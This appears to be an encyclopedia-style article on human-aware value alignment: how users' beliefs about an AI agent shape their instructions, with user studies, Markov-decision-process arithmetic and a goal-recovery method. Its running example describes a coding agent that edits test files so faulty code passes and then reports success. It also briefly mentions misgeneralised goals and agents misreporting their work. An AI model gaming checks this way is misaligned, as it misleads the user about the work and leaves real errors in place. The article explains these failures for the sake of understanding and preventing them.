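# Human-aware value alignment: taking account of what users believe about an AI agent

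## How a stated objective comes to differ from what the user wants

Human-aware value alignment is an approach to designing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that takes account of what users believe about the system they are instructing. People choose instructions based on what they think a system can do and how they expect it to carry out a task. If those beliefs are wrong, the system can follow an instruction exactly and still not do what the user wants. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with choosing sequences of actions, have proposed that the system explicitly model the user's beliefs about it and use that model to interpret instructions, plans and feedback.

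Suppose a programmer's billing program miscalculates due dates and fails three automated tests, which are short programs that compare its output with the correct answer. She asks a coding agent, an AI system that can read, write and run code on its own, to "make the tests pass". The agent changes the expected dates in the test files to match the faulty output, then reports that every test passes. The report is true, but the due dates are still wrong. She did not forbid editing the tests because she believed the agent would never do it.

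The programmer's instruction to the agent is the specified objective, a term that also covers goals, numerical rewards and feedback. The result she wanted, correct due dates, is the true objective, whether or not she put it into words. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023), following Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), defines value alignment as the problem of ensuring that an agent's pursuit of its specified objective satisfies the user's true one. It counts a specified goal as misaligned if even one available plan achieves that goal but misses the true one. By that test, the programmer's instruction was misaligned from the start, and would have been even if the agent had happened to repair the code. This defect is usually called misspecification.

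Many researchers use "value alignment" more loosely. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They describe value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that must also balance the conflicting demands of different groups. The billing case is narrower, since it involves one user, one task and a wish that she would recognise as met or unmet if she looked. Deciding whose values should prevail in a society is a separate problem, because a system that solved it could still misread her instruction.

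### Five sources of divergence

General accounts published in 2026 tend to sort such failures into two groups. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the goal that a developer or user gives a system is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between criteria that leave out important consequences and failures to learn the intended behaviour. The division is sound but coarse, because calling a goal an imperfect proxy does not explain how it came to be imperfect. Four different things can go wrong on the user's side alone, and they call for different remedies.

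The simplest way for the two to differ is a slip in wording. The programmer means the billing tests but types the name of the refunds folder. She knows what she wants, and her beliefs about the agent may be entirely right. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) explicitly excludes errors of this kind, such as a bug in the code of a reward function. The exclusion is reasonable because her beliefs about the agent don't explain the mistake.

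She might also type exactly what she meant but leave something out. "Make the tests pass" carries the unstated condition that the test files stay as they are, along with dozens of others, such as not deleting the billing module and not hard-coding the three answers. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) attributes the difficulty to AI systems typically lacking the shared context that people rely on when they communicate. It proposes giving people tools for writing more precise goals. Such tools should help with conditions that a user can recall when prompted, but much less with the rest. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan observe that a person asking for tea would never remember to specify water, because she cannot imagine making tea without it. If asked whether tea is all she needs, she would sincerely say yes, and her answer would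 not reveal the missing condition.

A false belief about the agent's abilities or situation works differently. Suppose the programmer thinks the agent has no permission to write to the test folder. If she were right, her instruction would be complete, because the agent could pass the tests only by repairing the code. She may also overestimate the agent's access, for example by thinking it can open the customer contract that defines the due dates when the contract is on a drive it cannot reach. She then has no reason to state the rule for due dates, and the agent has to guess it.

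The user may also understand the agent's abilities exactly but wrongly predict how it will pursue the objective. She knows that it can edit the tests, but she expects it to repair the code, as a colleague would, and overlooks that changing three dates is a shorter way to do what she literally asked. *Expectation Alignment* represents what the user believes the agent can do separately from what she predicts it will do, so that either can be wrong while the other is right.

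Sometimes the fault lies in training, and no instruction would have prevented it. Suppose the agent's developers rewarded it only for correct repairs, but correct code and passing tests went together in every training task. The agent may have learned to seek passing tests. It may then edit the test files even when told to correct the due dates and leave those files alone. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the standard experiments in which agents learned the wrong goal although the specification was correct. In the simple video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents still cleared the obstacles competently, but they ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper-right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese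 was elsewhere. In another game, agents trained with twice as many chests as keys. When researchers reversed the proportions, the agents collected every key, although only half were useful.

Human-aware methods deal mainly with unstated conditions, false beliefs about the agent and wrong predictions of its behavior. All three depend on what the user believes about the agent, and they can overlap. The programmer, for example, did not state the condition about test files because she thought the agent could not or would not break it. A typing error instead requires the agent to ask for confirmation, and a wrongly learned goal requires different training. An agent with such a goal could represent the programmer's beliefs perfectly and still pursue the wrong thing.

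It is unclear how much of the practical problem these methods can address. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan cite work by Booth and colleagues for the claim that people often misspecify rewards even when they make no transcription errors. That is a reason to look for other causes, but it does not show how many of the remaining cases come from false beliefs about the agent and how many from forgetfulness.

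### The user's model of the agent

*Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024) uses "theory of mind" in its standard psychological sense, meaning the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others and to predict behaviour from the beliefs, desires and intentions one infers. People also do this with machines. *Expectation Alignment* uses the term for the resulting beliefs that a user holds about an AI agent, or, more plainly, the user's model of the agent. This model covers what the user thinks the agent can do, what situation she thinks it is in, and how she thinks it chooses its actions. It need not be detailed or even conscious. Tulli and colleagues treat "model" as a device for discussing behaviour and make no claim about what goes on in anyone's head. Finding out what users actually believe takes surveys and experiments.

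An agent that tracks what its user believes about it needs a theory of mind. The ability to predict what a user expects is also a risk, because it lets the agent predict what she will not check. Bengio and colleagues list theory of mind, along with deception and persuasion, among the capabilities relevant to a system escaping human control.

Beliefs about the agent need to be kept separate from beliefs about the world. The programmer may be convinced that the three failing tests state the right due dates. If the tests are wrong, she is mistaken about the world, and an agent that changes the code to pass them will produce wrong dates however well it represents her view of the world. Her conviction that the agent cannot edit the tests, by contrast, is a belief about the agent. Tulli and colleagues therefore use two models, one for the person's own knowledge, abilities and goals and another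 for how the person perceives the agent.

On this analysis, which model matters more depends on the person's role. A supervisor or teacher fits her guidance to what she thinks the agent knows, so her perception of the agent is critical. For an end user, her own goals and knowledge come first, and her perception of the agent matters to the extent that it shapes what she expects and how she uses the system. Someone who types instructions to a coding agent and then relies on the result is both supervisor and end user, which is one reason the billing case is hard to settle by looking at her wishes alone.

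This line of thought comes from research on robots and planning systems that work alongside people. In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, a presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Kambhampati argued that building agents that get along with people takes more than adding a user interface afterwards. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, described the human-aware framework as an effort to unify scattered work on human–AI interaction using mental models, though they found the existing versions of the framework insufficient. The term "human-aware" is still used broadly, and Tulli and colleagues apply it even to a system whose designers considered its users and decided that no explicit model of them was necessary. The useful sense for value alignment is narrower, and covers methods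 that explicitly represent the user's model of the agent and use it to decide what to do.

Sreedharan (2023), in *Human-Aware AI*, compares people and AI systems to the two sides of the "double empathy problem", Milton's theory that autistic people's difficulties in social interaction arise in good part from differences between their style of communication and that of non-autistic people. Between a user and an AI system Sreedharan identifies three mismatches:

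- Knowledge of the task. The agent's records show that the test files are open to editing, and the programmer does not know this.
- Power of inference. Both may have the same facts, but the agent can search through thousands of ways to pass a test while she considers two or three.
- Vocabulary. She thinks in terms of customers and due dates. The agent's description of the task may contain only files, functions and test results, with no term for an invoice that is right.

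Three mismatches between the user and the agent help explain why a stated objective differs from what the user wants. Different knowledge leads the user to false beliefs about the agent, and unequal reasoning ability leads to wrong predictions. A gap in vocabulary can keep her from stating a condition she is aware of, because she can't express it in terms the agent can act on. Researchers first used these mismatches to work out what an agent should explain to a puzzled user. *Goal Alignment* instead uses them to reconstruct what the user expected when she gave the instruction.

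Research has covered what people know, how they reason and their vocabulary very unevenly. Tulli and colleagues searched for papers from four AI conferences between 2020 and 2023 and kept 46. The overwhelming majority modelled what people know, and most of those focused on people's own knowledge and goals, not their view of the agent. A few modelled how people reason, and the fewest dealt with vocabulary. Tulli and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword search misses some papers, but the small number on users' views of the agent fits the complaint in *Goal Alignment* that alignment research has overlooked those views.

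According to the same review, studies with human subjects are the most reliable way to judge whether a human-aware system works. Most of the formal alignment papers do not meet that standard. *Expectation Alignment*, for example, tests its method on small simulated grids and uses stored correct answers in place of a user's replies.

### The agent's choice as a Markov decision process

To compare what a user expects with what an agent does, researchers need a common way to describe decisions with uncertain results, and they usually use a Markov decision process. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as "tests failing", "code repaired" or "tests edited". Actions are what the agent can do. Transitions give the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and the action.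 The reward is a number for taking an action in a state, and it represents the objective. A policy is a rule that names an action for every state. Solving the process means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

Some invented numbers show the machinery at work. Let the programmer's instruction be worth 10 points at the step where the tests pass, and let every step of delay multiply the points by 0.9. Editing the tests always succeeds at once, so it is worth 10. An attempt to repair the code succeeds with probability 0.6, and after a failure the agent can try again one step later. If V is the worth of repairing until it works, then

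V = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.9 × V

The first term covers success now, and the second covers failure, after which the agent faces the same prospect again, with its value discounted. Solving for V gives 6 / 0.64, or about 9.4, so the best policy is to edit the tests.

The programmer pictures the problem without the editing action. In that version, repairing the code is the best policy, and the same 10 points produce exactly what she wants. The domain is everything in the process apart from the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan write D^H for the domain as the user believes it to be and D^R for the one with which the agent plans. Her reward produces the behavior she wants in D^H but not in D^R, and examining the reward alone would not reveal this. The formal work makes the convenient assumption that D^R is correct, but a real coding agent can also be wrong about its own permissions.

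The programmer could also understand the whole domain correctly, including the editing action, and still wrongly predict which policy is best. Few people would work out the two values, 10 and 9.4, in their heads, and *Expectation Alignment* cites psychological evidence that people handle probabilities badly.

### How people choose their instructions

The agent also needs some account of how the user arrived at her words. If it assumes that she always picks the best instruction available, it will treat every lapse as a considered decision. Noisy-rational choice is a more forgiving assumption: people choose better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in the option's value. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest it as a psychologically feasible stand-in for the user's reasoning. For two options A and B with values v(A) and v(B), the formula is

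P(A) = exp(β × v(A)) / [exp(β × v(A)) + exp(β × v(B))]

Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes close to always choosing the best. With more than two options, the denominator has a term for each.

Suppose the programmer is choosing between a short instruction, "make the tests pass", and a longer one that adds "without changing the test files". She believes that the agent cannot edit the tests, so she expects both instructions to lead to the same repair, and the short one saves typing. If the short one has a value of 2 and the longer one a value of 1, with β = 1, the probability that she types the short one is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), about 73 per cent. Now suppose she still wants correct due dates but knows the agent might edit the tests. The value of the short instruction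 drops to 0, and the probability that she types it falls to 1 / (1 + 2.72), about 27 per cent.

A different programmer, who does not mind edited tests, would also value the short instruction at 2 and the long one at 1, and would also type the short one 73 per cent of the time. If an agent receives the short instruction and assumes that its user knows what it can do, it will compare this 73 per cent with the 27 per cent expected from a user who does mind. It will then treat the instruction as evidence, at odds of nearly three to one, that the user does not mind. If it instead assumes that the user believes such edits are impossible, both figures are 73 per cent, and the agent learns nothing about the user's wishes from the missing clause. Only the second assumption is correct for the programmer whose invoices are wrong.

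There is a good case that an aligned system only needs to infer what its user wants, without representing how she sees it. A coding agent that had learned from thousands of programmers that they object to edited tests would have left the files alone, with no model of anybody's beliefs. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the user's beliefs about the agent skew any information she provides, so a system that ignores those beliefs will draw the wrong conclusions about what she wants. The billing case doesn't show which view is right, because what programmers want from their tests is so widely known. Inferring what a user wants is harder when she has an unusual wish and a mistaken picture of the agent, because experience with other people gives little guidance and her own words mislead.

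## What people believe about AI systems and how it shapes their instructions

The argument for modelling users' beliefs depends on whether real users hold mistaken beliefs about AI systems and whether those beliefs change what they ask for. Researchers have studied crowd workers judging a model's answers, experts writing reward functions and professionals directing software agents. Many people trust an AI system's answers more than they should, but some experienced users write long, rigid instructions because they expect an AI to take every word literally.

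### Trusting a system too far

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most coding agents, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell when such a model is right. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which chatbots don't normally display.

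Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, a person who was only guessing would rate the correct one higher half the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, while the models' own probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. On the exam questions, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject judged the answers no better than the others did.

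UC Irvine (2025) announced the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and said that people generally overestimate the accuracy of these models. The size of the overestimate may partly reflect the researchers' choice of questions. These came from across the range of the models' confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Anyone used to more reliable answers would look overconfident on that set. The choice of questions is less likely to explain people's poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because that measure does not depend on the share of answers that were right.

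Steyvers and colleagues also tried explanations that opened with phrases such as "I am not sure". When they kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a wrong answer with a right one. The billing programmer, by contrast, knows the rule for due dates and could type it out if she learned that the agent could not open the customer contract.

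Before delegating a task, a user also has to guess how well a system will do something she has never seen it try. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses across 79 kinds of task. Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not change it.

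When people did change their minds, they followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. It predicted that a wrong answer would change their estimate 46 per cent of the time on average, and a right answer 32 per cent. Some of the changes were mistaken. For example, respondents who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 got the arithmetic wrong even though it had solved the economics problem.

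Vafa and colleagues use two hypothetical models to show why a more capable system can serve its user worse. The first model can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who correctly judges what the first model can do might send it 100 arithmetic questions and get 100 right answers. She assumes that the second can do all mathematics, so she sends it 100 questions of each of the three kinds and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, she scores 100 with the first model and 200 − 100c with the second. The more capable model therefore leaves her worse off if c is greater than 1.

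The researchers then compared eight real models with the beliefs people would probably form about them. When they gave right and wrong answers equal weight, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they weighted errors as heavily as a user would if they delegated only when 99 per cent sure, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. The difference is slight, and the estimate rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. Nobody in the study delegated anything, and all eight models are now several generations old. The experiment supports the claim that people generalise wrongly from what they see better than it supports the claim that stronger models make the problem worse.

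Neither experiment involved writing instructions, so the claim that overestimating a system leads people to instruct it badly is an inference, though a plausible one. A programmer who has watched an agent fix a difficult bug may assume that it can also find the contract, and so leave out the rule that the contract contains.

### Writing for a literal reader

*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how beliefs about an AI change what people write. The researchers recruited 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, Google DeepMind, all with extensive experience of AI tools that work for long stretches unaided. Each participant chose a project that would take months, such as building a note-taking tool or planning a home renovation. They spent 20 minutes specifying it for a human colleague and 20 minutes specifying it for an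 AI, in an order that varied between participants. They were told that the AI was competent, ran on the latest models, and could search the internet, write documents and run code.

The specifications for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague 175. They also differed in kind. Participants gave a colleague a goal and some possible directions, but gave the AI templates, lists of outputs, approved sources and points at which it had to stop and report. In interviews, they explained the difference by four beliefs about whom they were writing for:

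- Judgement. Participants expected a colleague to work out what they really needed, and an AI to follow the letter of the request. One worried that an AI told to use a database would pick a sophisticated system that was a nightmare to maintain, where a colleague would choose something simpler.
- Drive. They thought a colleague needed motivation and an AI needed brakes. An AI would "just steamroll right ahead", said one designer, who required daily reports from it.
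- Knowledge. They trusted a colleague's expertise because hiring had already tested it. They thought an AI knew a great deal but might draw on the wrong part of it, so the participant planning a renovation listed the city departments and records that it should consult.
- Capacity. They treated human attention as scarce and an AI's as almost unlimited. They would spare a colleague thousands of files but give them all to an AI, and one participant planned to have several pairs of agents compete on the same work.

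The same person can therefore expect too little of an AI in one respect and too much in another. The belief in near-unlimited capacity may be an overestimate. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one developer said that after 30 minutes or an hour an agent had accumulated too much context and began doing things he had not asked for. A user who hands over every file to be safe could make such a failure more likely.

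Petridis and colleagues did not test the other three beliefs against what the models could do, so it is unclear whether those beliefs were wrong. The researchers expect step-by-step instructions to become less necessary as systems get better at inferring intent. They also suggest that years of using systems trained to follow instructions have taught people to give direct commands. If so, some of what participants wrote for the AI may reflect habits learned from older systems.

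The study shows that people write differently for an AI because of what they believe about it, but the researchers never ran the specifications, so they can't say whether the longer ones produce better or worse work. The participants were also unusual. They worked at one technology company, where they rarely saw the cost of computing, and many were used to writing detailed specifications. The researchers suggest that people without that training might respond to the same distrust by giving informal instructions or by not delegating at all.

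Users who expect little of an agent distort their instructions by adding details they think it needs. For example, the billing programmer might doubt that the agent can trace the faulty calculation and tell it to change line 40 of a particular file, when the fault is actually on line 52. If the agent treats line 40 as a requirement rather than her guess, it will edit the wrong code instead of looking further. But an agent cannot safely treat every detailed step as a sign of distrust. One participant in the study told the AI to wait for her approval of its search criteria before starting a literature review, and she presumably meant it. The agent may not be able to tell from the wording alone which steps the user cares about and which she added only because she thought it needed them.

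Low expectations can also make people spell out freedoms they would take for granted with a colleague. The designer who required daily reports also told the AI to explore as widely as it saw fit. The specifications for colleagues included no such permission because participants assumed a colleague would explore anyway. An agent that interpreted omissions the same way in both kinds of specification would therefore misread one of them.

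### Misjudging how an agent pursues a reward

People can know what an agent can do and still misjudge how it will choose among its options. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues found this among specialists in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn behaviour from rewards. They asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could by choosing a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The agent moved around a simple simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at every step it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty.

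Fifty-three per cent of the experts wrote reward functions that failed to encode the task, so the best policy under their rewards departed significantly from what they intended. Sixty-eight per cent tailored their rewards too closely to their chosen algorithm or settings, so the rewards would work less well with others. Booth and colleagues traced some of the failures to a misunderstanding of what a reward does. The experts typically treated it as a rating of how good each situation and action was, whereas a learning algorithm optimises the total reward over time.

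Some invented numbers show how sensible ratings can add up to the wrong behaviour. An expert gives the agent 1 point for each step on which it is fed, 0.9 for being hungry but not thirsty, and nothing for being both hungry and thirsty. Each rating looks reasonable, and being fed scores highest. Suppose the agent eats for 10 steps before it becomes thirsty, then walks 6 steps to the water and 6 steps back. Leaving discounting aside, one round earns

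10 × 1 + 6 × 0 + 6 × 0.9 = 15.4

That averages 0.7 points per step over 22 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.9 on almost every step, or about 0.8 on average once thirst is included. The best policy is therefore never to eat, even though the expert rated eating highest.

The expert in this example understands the food, the water and the rules of movement, but she misunderstands how the agent weighs one step against the next. Such errors are hard to blame on inexperience, since the participants were specialists working on a small problem. It is less clear how often these errors arise in ordinary use, since a reward function is an unusual kind of instruction. Booth and colleagues also report that the misunderstanding contributed to the faulty rewards, but do not attribute all of them to it.

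Designers who develop a reward function by trial and error, watching the agent and adjusting the numbers, can still end up with the wrong one. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward function this way. The agent a designer watches was trained with one algorithm and one group of settings. If it happens to behave well, she may conclude that her reward expresses the task even when a better optimiser would find a policy she never wanted.

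### Directing agents at work

Studies of people using agents in their jobs are closer to the billing case, though they rely more on what users report. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, and 12 of the 17 used coding agents every day. The interviews covered what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work.

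Before delegating, the developers tried to limit what an agent could do, choosing limits based on the failures they had seen or could imagine. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others spent little time on the settings and accepted the defaults. The billing programmer's silence about the test files fits this pattern.

The developers also struggled to judge how much detail an agent needed. One over-explained, telling an agent to write in Python when he thought that was obvious. Others described plans with too little detail, which led the agent to misread the goal or miss a constraint. A developer left an agent to work alone without fixing technical decisions in advance, because he assumed it would carry its earlier decisions forward. It made a decision in one part of the project and a conflicting one hours later, and he learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone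 again.

He describes a failure caused by a wrong belief about an agent, but this is one person's memory. The researchers did not compare the agent's instructions with its output or set out to estimate how common such failures are. They recruited partly through personal contacts and describe the work as exploratory. The five developers from other companies reported similar experiences, which is some evidence that the difficulties are not limited to one employer.

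Mistaken beliefs also affect how users check an agent's work. The developers often treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These shortcuts save time, and most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it was working. In the billing case, the agent's plan might mention only making the tests pass, and the altered tests would pass. The programmer's review would then not correct her mistaken view of the agent, and any feedback she gave would reward the wrong repair.

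Some evidence suggests that regular use will correct these beliefs. The developer who stopped leaving agents alone changed his instructions after a failure, and another said that knowing what an agent usually gets wrong helped him guide it. Petridis and colleagues suggest that users may give less detailed instructions as an agent builds up a good record, much as managers do with new staff. They have not followed users over time to test this.

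Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that extended use of automated systems wears down the attention and skill people need to supervise them. Users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop reading what they approve, and agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work. This is a position paper without new data, and its account of shortcuts draws on the same developer interviews, so it does not independently confirm what they found.

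The two views are easier to reconcile if some failures are visible and others are not. Conflicting decisions in a codebase eventually cause trouble that a developer notices, but edited tests produce a reassuring report, and the wrong due dates may surface only when a customer complains. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right ones. This suggests that an agent that hides its errors, even unintentionally, keeps users from seeing the evidence most likely to change their minds. Each apparent success also gives them another reason to keep leaving the condition out of their instructions.

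### Connecting beliefs, instructions and results

The reward experiment comes closest to tracing a mistaken belief to its consequences. Booth and colleagues set the task, so they knew what the experts were trying to achieve and could work out which behaviour each reward favoured. But the experts supplied a handful of numbers rather than written instructions to an agent with access to real files. Petridis and colleagues collected realistic instructions and the beliefs behind them, but not the results of carrying them out. The two experiments on trust compared beliefs with models' answers, but involved no instructions.

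In a direct test, researchers would ask programmers what they think a coding agent can do and how they expect it to behave, record the instructions the programmers write, run the agent and have the programmers inspect the result. The researchers would also need to correct the beliefs of some participants, chosen at random, before those participants write their instructions. Otherwise, false beliefs and failed tasks might be linked only because hurried users are worse both at learning about their tools and at writing instructions.

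## Recovering a goal from a plan made under false beliefs

Formal work on human-aware alignment examines what an agent can still learn from a user whose beliefs are mistaken. In *Goal Alignment* (preprint 2023, AAAI proceedings 2024), Mechergui and Sreedharan study a user who states a goal and suggests a plan for reaching it. The agent may be unable to carry out her plan, but the plan is still evidence of what she wants.

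In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and a robot that did only what she said would use them. She wants good leaves, but she forgot to say so or never considered that the robot might use any others. She does suggest that the robot fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot has to work out what she hoped her plan would achieve and find another way to do it.

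### The tea request in classical planning

Mechergui and Sreedharan use classical planning, which is simpler than a Markov decision process because the result of every action is certain and the agent has a goal instead of a reward. A fact is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the ladder is in the kitchen". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, so ten facts allow 2^10 = 1,024 states.

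Each action has preconditions, facts that must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Climbing the ladder might require the ladder to be next to the cupboard, and would make "the robot is on the ladder" true and "the robot is on the floor" false. A goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end, and it leaves everything else open. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where all the goal's facts are true. The best plan is the one with the fewest actions.

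People often blame misalignment on the difficulty of writing reward functions, but in this setting the user specifies a goal instead. Booth and colleagues found that even specialists write faulty reward functions, whereas Mechergui and Sreedharan cite psychological evidence that people naturally plan in terms of goals and subgoals. If a user can still misspecify a simple goal, the complexity of rewards can't be the only cause of misalignment.

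Whether a specified goal is misaligned depends on the robot as well as the user. The goal is misaligned if some plan that works in the robot's own model, starting from its real situation, would achieve it without achieving the user's true goal. The request for tea is misaligned in a kitchen with two kinds of leaves, but the same request from the same user would be aligned if the kitchen had only good leaves and nothing else could go wrong.

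The full problem has seven parts, and the robot knows all of them except the answers to its questions.

| Part | Symbol | In the tea example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own model | D^R | It can't climb ladders |
| The real starting state | I^R | Poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, good ones out of reach |
| The specified goal | G^H | The tea is ready |
| The user's model of the robot's actions | D^H | It can climb ladders |
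| The starting state as the user believes it to be | I^H | The same kitchen, in this case |
| The user's plan | π^H | Fetch the ladder, place it, climb it, take the good leaves, make the tea |
| The user's answers | O | Yes or no to "do you care about this fact?" |

The true goal, G*, is not on the list because the robot has to plan for it without knowing it.

### Narrowing down the true goal

The user's plan would fail at the third step in the robot's own model, but every step works in the user's model. The robot can therefore simulate the plan to the end in the user's model and record which facts are true in the final state, which is the one the user imagines. With a few invented details, those facts are that the tea is ready, it has good leaves in it, it has water in it, the ladder is in the kitchen, the ladder is next to the cupboard, and the robot has climbed the ladder.

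Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that she really wants everything she asked for and that her plan, as she understands it, would give her everything she wants. The true goal therefore lies between the specified goal and the imagined final state, S:

G^H ⊆ G* ⊆ S

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Her goal may include good leaves, the position of the ladder, or both. It can't include biscuits, because nothing in her plan produces any. The robot could not work out this upper limit without a model of her beliefs about the robot.

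The robot tries to match the outcome she imagined and does not need to imitate her plan. If she also cares about how the robot does the job, the designers can express that as a fact about the final state. For example, "the robot has climbed the ladder" stays true after the robot comes down. The method also works if she describes how she would make the tea herself. The robot then simulates her plan using a model of her abilities.

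Both limits can fail with real users. Some people in a study by Petridis and colleagues gave an AI detailed instructions because they doubted its judgement. If the billing programmer tells an agent to change line 40 when the fault is on line 52, her specified goal includes a guess. Under this method, the agent assumes that she wants every fact she specified and never asks her about it, so it would have to change line 40.

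The upper limit fails when a user underestimates the robot. Suppose she wants warm milk in her tea but thinks the robot can't work the microwave. Her plan uses cold milk, so "the milk is cold" becomes part of the imagined state. A robot that can work the microwave may then serve cold milk without asking. Mechergui and Sreedharan exclude this case by assuming that the imagined state contains everything the user wants, so their method can't recover a wish she gave up because she thought the robot couldn't fulfill it.

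The robot also works out the imagined state by deriving what follows from the user's beliefs, but she may not have made those inferences herself. She might know that climbing the ladder leaves muddy footprints on it and still not picture a muddy ladder. The robot would then count the mud among the things she might want.

### Why unwanted side effects need facts of their own

A classical goal lists only facts that must be true, so a plan can achieve it and still cause any amount of damage along the way. Suppose the robot can reach the good leaves with a long grabber but knocks a jar off the shelf. "The jar is broken" is now true, though it was not part of the imagined state. The planner still accepts the plan because it checks only whether the goal's facts are true.

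Mechergui and Sreedharan deal with this by adding the opposites of existing facts. The designers add "the jar is intact", which is true at the start and becomes false whenever "the jar is broken" becomes true. Nothing in the user's plan breaks the jar, so "the jar is intact" is still true in the final state she imagines. The robot must now either keep the jar intact or ask whether she minds if it breaks.

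The same technique would cover the billing case. "The test files are unchanged" is true at the start and becomes false if the agent edits the tests. If the programmer suggested finding the faulty calculation, correcting it and running the tests, the state she imagined would include this fact. An agent that could repair the code would then do so without editing the tests or asking her anything. In the original case she gave only a short instruction, so the agent would have no plan to run in her model. Mechergui and Sreedharan later extended the approach to users who supply a reward function.

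If every fact has an opposite, the imagined state describes the world completely, and the robot can satisfy it only by reproducing that world exactly. Taking the grabber off its hook would then conflict with the imagined state, because the user pictured the robot using the ladder and leaving the grabber where it was. The robot would have to put the grabber back or ask about it. Designers can reduce such questions by adding fewer opposites, but this leaves some side effects unguarded against. They also have to think of including the jar, because the method can protect only what the model's facts describe.

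### Deciding what to ask

The robot begins with two checks that require no questions. If it can't achieve even the specified goal, it reports that no plan exists. If it can achieve the entire imagined state, it does so, since a state with everything the user pictured must include whatever part of it she wanted. Otherwise it asks about one fact at a time, with questions such as "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" It stops when one of three things happens:

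- The user says yes, she cares about a fact that the robot can't achieve. No plan will satisfy her.
- She has said yes to several facts that the robot can't achieve together with the specified goal. Again, no plan will satisfy her.
- The robot finds a plan that achieves the specified goal, everything she has said yes to, and everything it has not yet asked about.

In the worst case the robot asks about every fact in the imagined state, so it always finds a suitable plan if one exists. This guarantee depends on the user answering correctly and on the robot having the right model of her beliefs.

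In this setting, a goal is either fully met or not met. If the user cares about good leaves and the robot can't reach them, the procedure ends with no plan, even though she might prefer tea made from poor leaves to no tea.

The number of questions depends on their order. Mechergui and Sreedharan rank the facts by the value of asking about each one:

value of asking about f = p × V(yes) + (1 − p) × V(no)

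Here p is the probability that fact f belongs to the true goal. V(yes) and V(no) measure how certain the robot would be, after each answer, about whether it can satisfy the user. A value of 1 means complete certainty, either that it can or that it cannot.

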